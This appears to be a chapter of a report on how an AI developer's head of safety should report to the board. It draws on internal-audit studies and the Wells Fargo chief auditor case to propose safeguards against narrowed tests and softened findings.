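Outsiders have more faith in internal auditors who report to the board. *The Effects of Internal Audit Structure on Perceived Financial Statement Fraud Prevention* (James, 2003) found that bank lending officers were more confident that internal auditors would prevent fraud in the accounts if the auditors reported to the audit committee instead of senior management.

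The lenders judged the arrangement from a description and could not see what the auditors would tell the committee. An AI developer could likewise win the confidence of investors and customers by announcing that its head of safety reports to the board, even if the directors learn nothing new. Outsiders should therefore ask for evidence that the reporting line keeps the directors informed.

Better evidence comes from what auditors do. In *Serving Two Masters*, Abbott, Parker and Peters (2010) surveyed heads of internal audit at large American companies. Where the audit committee had more of the oversight relative to management, internal audit spent more of its budget on internal controls work. Committees may have caused this by asking for such work, or companies that care about controls may tend to have both active committees and auditors who examine controls.

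Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, compared the independence and competence of internal audit departments with the quality of their companies' accounts. Neither was associated with better accounts without the other. This too is a correlation, but it adds to the worry about an independent safety auditor who can't recognise a poor test.

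### How often auditors come under pressure

Larry Rittenberg, the accounting professor who advised auditors to schedule regular private sessions, and Patricia Miller of Deloitte surveyed about 500 heads of internal audit in North America. They also interviewed audit heads around the world and ran focus groups, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings*. Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* gives the main results:

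- 54.7% had received an instruction to omit or modify an important finding at least once;
- 49.0% had received an instruction not to audit a high-risk area;
- 31.5% had received an instruction to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone.

The pressure ranged from cuts in staff and budgets to threats of dismissal and even of violence.

A much larger survey, which Rittenberg used in *Ethics and Pressure*, produced a lower figure. It drew answers from 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries. The magazine *CFO* reports that 23% said someone had directed them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg added the two groups together to get a "pressure score" of 34%, but this counts everyone who declined to answer as having been pressured.

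The surveys' results differ partly because of who answered. Only 26% of respondents to the global survey were heads of internal audit, and 44% were ordinary staff, whom executives have less reason to pressure. A head of safety is more exposed to pressure than ordinary staff are, so the North American figure is probably the better guide to what she should expect over her career.

Neither result shows how many auditors gave in, or whether those who reported to the board resisted more often. Audit heads who had felt pressure mostly blamed top executives, but some blamed the board or the audit committee. Rittenberg notes that auditors who resist sometimes suffer pay cuts, unwanted transfers or dismissal. This is the reason for giving directors control over a head of safety's pay and removal.

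Telling an auditor to stay out of a risky area may do more harm than telling them to change a finding, because without an audit there is no finding to report. An auditor who has to delete a finding still knows what it said and can take it to a director later.

### Wells Fargo's chief auditor

At Wells Fargo, thousands of employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. David Julian became the bank's chief auditor in 2012. He reported to the chair of the board's audit and examination committee, sent the committee quarterly reports and an annual risk assessment, and regularly spoke at its meetings. He had much better access to directors than WorldCom's head of internal audit had before 2002.

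The fullest account of what went wrong is the *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), in which the OCC, a bank regulator, fined Julian $7 million after a 38-day hearing. Julian disputes that he failed in his duties.

Julian read about the sales abuses in the Los Angeles Times in October 2013 and raised them that month at a meeting of management's risk committee. From 2014 to 2016 that committee almost always ranked sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks. Yet the 2014 audit plan included no audit of how branch staff opened accounts. Julian's reports to directors that year cited two audits as covering sales conduct, but one had examined telephone sales and the other online sales.

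An audit planned for 2015 would have covered the branches. Paul McLinko, who oversaw audits of the retail bank and reported to Julian, prepared a description for the directors that gave its focus as "account-opening and sales practices". In October 2015 McLinko approved dropping sales practices from the audit. The directors received the old description again in November and in February 2016. Julian testified that he did not learn of the change until March. The committee's later papers mentioned only account opening, with no note that sales practices had been dropped.

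Meanwhile, Julian was telling directors that controls were generally effective. In May 2015, shortly after the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank, he told the board's risk committee that audits had found nothing systemic, according to a former executive and the company secretary's handwritten notes. That October, his department rated the bank's management of sales practices as needing improvement but did not share the rating outside the department. Directors first heard of a poor rating in May 2017, after the bank had abandoned its sales goals.

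McLinko became close to the people he audited, and it took no threats. He told his staff that he wanted the retail bank's executives to consider them "more of a partner", and he assured those executives that the committee's reports would contain no surprises. Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's risk officer, edited a draft audit report, and changes she made remained in the final version.

Julian also had a chance to affect executives' pay. In 2016 he was a non-voting member of a committee that recommended how much to cut bonuses for poor risk management. He knew of five formal OCC criticisms, a critical consultant's report and his own department's poor rating. The OCC found no evidence that he raised any of them. In its memo, the committee recommended cutting Russ Anderson's bonus by 4%, or $9,100.

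Julian argued that the board already knew about the sales problem and that reporting it again would have buried more useful warnings. The OCC answered that a problem that had lasted nearly four years needed to be reported again. Julian was right that directors have limited attention. But directors who had read the newspaper still didn't know that no auditor had tested account opening in the branches, and only the auditors could have told them.

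### A disputed case

The OCC sought a $2 million penalty from Julian in 2020 and raised it to $7 million before the hearing. Julian appealed to a federal court after the final decision. In April 2025 the OCC (2025) settled with him for $100,000 and with McLinko, whose penalty had been $1.5 million, for $50,000. It also issued a personal cease-and-desist order against each man. Neither admitted the allegations, according to *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*. No federal court ruled on whether they had done wrong.

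In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian says that he fully performed his duties and that the OCC went after him to hide its own poor supervision. He points to a May 2015 email in which an OCC examiner wrote that management was the issue and that the regulator was trying to "pin the tail" on the wrong donkey. The OCC admitted in 2017 that it had been too slow to act on the sales problem. It later settled its last case, against Russ Anderson, with the penalty reduced from $10 million to nothing (American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*).

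The small settlements leave it uncertain how much blame Julian deserves. For someone designing a reporting line, they matter less than the bank's own papers and what the two men said. In September 2016 Julian wrote to a colleague that he would like to say his department had tested for such activity in the retail bank, but "I don't think we did". McLinko testified that he had approved the narrower audit. Even if both men acted in good faith, the committee continued to believe that auditors were examining something they were not.

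### Careers that lead back into research

A head of safety and her staff usually have the same training as the researchers whose models they test. Their next jobs may well be in research or product, where the budgets are larger. A tester who hopes to join the team behind a new model has a reason to judge it generously, much like an auditor who hopes to move into management.

The results from Hoos and colleagues suggest that a developer with this career path needs a reporting line to the board more than other developers do. The developer should also limit the conflict of interest directly. Calder AI could bar its head of safety from taking a research or product job for 12 months after she last advised on a release, unless the safety committee agrees. A tester who applies to join a research team should stop working on that team's models the same day.

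Broader bans would be a mistake. Testers who have recently worked in research know where models tend to break, and the 2016 study by Abbott and colleagues gives little reason to sacrifice competence for independence. Junior staff could keep moving between research and the safety team in both directions. For senior staff, the developer can make leaving less tempting by creating well-paid posts inside the safety team, so that promotion doesn't require a transfer.

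### Directors who cannot follow the evidence

Suppose Calder's testers put 200 questions about making poisons to a new model, and it gives a dangerous answer to four. One director may find 2% reassuring, while another may conclude that the company is about to sell a product that teaches people to make poisons. If the head of safety can't predict which reaction she will get, she may prefer to say only that the risk is "low".

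Calder can avoid some of this by agreeing on what a result means before anyone runs the test. With its adviser's help, the committee might decide that the risk is high if a chemist judges even one answer to be both correct and hard to find elsewhere. The head of safety would then be applying the committee's rule when she reports a high risk, which should make her feel less exposed.

The members of the Wells Fargo committee could have understood without technical expertise that an audit of online sales did not cover branches, but they needed someone to tell them so plainly. Every safety report should therefore include a short list of what the tests left out, such as languages other than English, versions that only employees use, or customers who can retrain the model.

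### Fear of alarming the board

A head of safety may also worry that directors will overreact, blame her or stop trusting her if the danger never materialises. Calder can make it harder for her to soften a rating by having the lead tester record their own, with reasons, before anyone drafts the board's paper. The paper would show both ratings and explain any difference. She may have a good reason for hers, such as a safeguard the tester didn't know about.

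This won't help if the testers soften their ratings because they know directors will see them. The chair's behaviour matters more in the long run. If the chair's first question after a bad result is "why didn't you prevent this?", the testers will probably make the next result sound better. The chair could instead ask what the team needs and leave the question of fault for another meeting.

Directors should also compare the rating they received for each release with what customers managed to do with the model in the year that followed. A developer with three or four releases a year will not have enough cases for useful statistics, but two "low" ratings followed by two serious incidents would warrant a long discussion.

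### The yearly confirmation of independence

A head of safety could confirm to the committee each year that she has proper access to evidence and to directors, just as auditors confirm their independence.

On its own, the confirmation is weak. An auditor who has been captured may not know it. McLinko told the hearing that auditors need to maintain their independence, and he would presumably have signed a form to that effect. A signature becomes more useful if the person signing has to attach facts that someone else can check. Calder's head of safety could list:

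- each test that she dropped, shortened or narrowed after the committee had approved it, and who asked for the change;
- each request for a model, record or log that someone refused or answered late;
- each finding that an executive asked her to change;
- each member of her team who applied for a job in research or product;
- each change to her own budget, staff, pay or superior.

The chief executive and the lead tester should each fill in the same list without seeing the head of safety's, so that the committee can concentrate on the differences. If the lead tester reports three narrowed tests and the head of safety reports none, the head of safety may have forgotten them or thought them trivial, and the directors should find out which. Three empty lists would be suspicious at a company that releases models under time pressure.

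### The external assessment

An internal audit department has an external assessment every five years, in which a qualified outsider compares its work with the professional standards. The board should receive the full results directly from that person. The department can instead assess itself and have an independent outsider validate its conclusions, which is cheaper but gives the department more influence over what the outsider looks at.

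Five years between assessments is too long for an AI developer. A developer that puts out a major release every 110 days would release about 16 models in that time. The misconduct covered by the Wells Fargo case lasted less than four years, so it could have begun and ended between two on-time assessments.

An assessor who mainly reads policies can miss the problem even when the assessment is well timed. Wells Fargo's audit charter made the auditors responsible for checking that the bank managed fraud risk effectively and that its pay schemes encouraged proper behaviour. Someone comparing that charter with the professional standards would have found little to criticise.

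A developer should have its first assessment about a year after it sets up the reporting line, and then one every two years. It should bring the next one forward if the head of safety leaves, the safety team gets a new superior or a serious incident surprises the directors. The assessor will probably be a team of two people, one who knows auditing and one who knows AI testing. Neither should have sold other work to the developer recently or hope to do so soon.

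An assessor could judge a separate safety auditor against the IIA's standards. A head of safety has no comparable professional standards, so the assessor would have to judge her reporting line against the charter and the committee's minimum set of tests. The committee should approve the criteria beforehand, or the assessor may endorse whatever the company already does.

### Following findings up to the board

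In the most valuable part of the assessment, the assessor would pick findings from the testers' original logs and trace each one through the drafts to the paper that reached the directors. This would show whether the finding arrived, whether it became milder on the way, and who changed it. At Wells Fargo, this could have turned up both the rating that never left the audit department and the outdated description of the branch audit.

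Small samples can easily miss softened findings. Suppose Calder's testers record 40 significant findings in a year and someone softens four of them. An assessor who picks ten at random has about a 30% chance of missing all four. Picking 20 reduces that to about 5%. With numbers this small, the assessor might as well check all 40, which would probably take a few days. At a larger developer, the assessor could check every finding the testers rated high and a random sample of the rest.

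Calder could do a trace every year, between full assessments, and could have its separate safety auditor do it, if it has one. The head of safety should not choose the findings or the person who traces them.

The committee can test the emergency route more directly with a yearly drill. The chair could ask the head of safety to send the directors a practice objection, without telling them the date in advance, and time how long each director takes to answer. A director who takes four days to notice a message would be too slow to help in a dispute ten days before launch.

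### Warning signs

Directors can spot problems before an assessment. Most reporting failures leave records, but to notice one, someone has to compare two documents that are normally kept in different departments.

| Warning sign | Record that would reveal it | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings become milder on their way to the directors | Testers' logs, dated drafts and the final board paper | Inside access only |
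| A test shrinks, but the committee's papers keep the old description | Approved test plan and the logs of what the team ran | Inside access only |
| Tests avoid the place where the danger lies | Test scope next to figures on how customers use the model | Outsiders in part, if the developer publishes its test methods |
| A top risk on management's list is missing from the safety report | Management's risk register and the committee's papers | Inside access only |
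| Executives edit findings before directors see them | Version history of the report | Inside access only |
| The committee hears no bad news for a year | Committee minutes next to the incident log | Inside access only, though outsiders can count public incidents |
| Testers move to the teams whose models they have just approved | Personnel records next to release recommendations | Outsiders in part, from public career profiles |
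| The head of safety leaves, or gets a new superior, soon after an objection | Committee minutes, the charter and organisation charts | Outsiders can see many departures, but rarely the objection |
| Safety testing gets less computing time per model | Computing logs and the release calendar | Inside access only |
| Private sessions get shorter or disappear | Committee calendar and minutes | Inside access only |
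| Executives' bonuses ignore serious safety findings | Pay committee papers next to safety reports | Outsiders in part, if the company discloses executives' pay |
| A new charter weakens the line to the board | Successive versions of the charter | Outsiders, if the developer publishes it |

Any one of these can have an innocent explanation. A test may shrink because the team found a quicker method, and a budget may fall because the whole company is saving money. A cut to the safety team's computing time should worry directors more if the research teams got an increase, or if the cut came a month after the head of safety opposed a launch.

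The chair could have the committee's secretary or the safety auditor compare the records each quarter. The first two rows deserve the most attention because they concern what directors are told, and a change there can make every other report look better than it should.

### What outsiders can find out

Investors, journalists and researchers can check that the arrangement exists. They can read a published charter, see who sits on the committee, notice when a head of safety leaves, and compare the tests in a model's published report with those the company promised in its safety framework. If a promised test is missing from the report, anyone can ask the company why.

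Outsiders can't see whether the head of safety softened a finding, because the drafts and logs stay inside the company. The detailed account of Wells Fargo's audits exists because a regulator could demand documents and question witnesses, and the hearing covered more than 3,000 exhibits. Inside access doesn't guarantee effective oversight, since OCC examiners supervised the bank throughout the scandal.

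Outsiders can still discover the underlying problem. Newspaper reporters wrote about Wells Fargo's sales abuses in 2013, about three years before the full scandal broke. A safety committee should therefore read what outside researchers and customers report about the company's models, and ask the head of safety about anything important she has not mentioned.

A developer that wants outsiders to trust its reporting line could publish each year how many private sessions the committee held, how many required tests the company narrowed or dropped, how many objections reached the directors and how many releases they delayed. These figures would reveal no model secrets. The external assessor should check them against the minutes and logs before publication, because a company that hides bad news from its directors could also leave it out of a public report.
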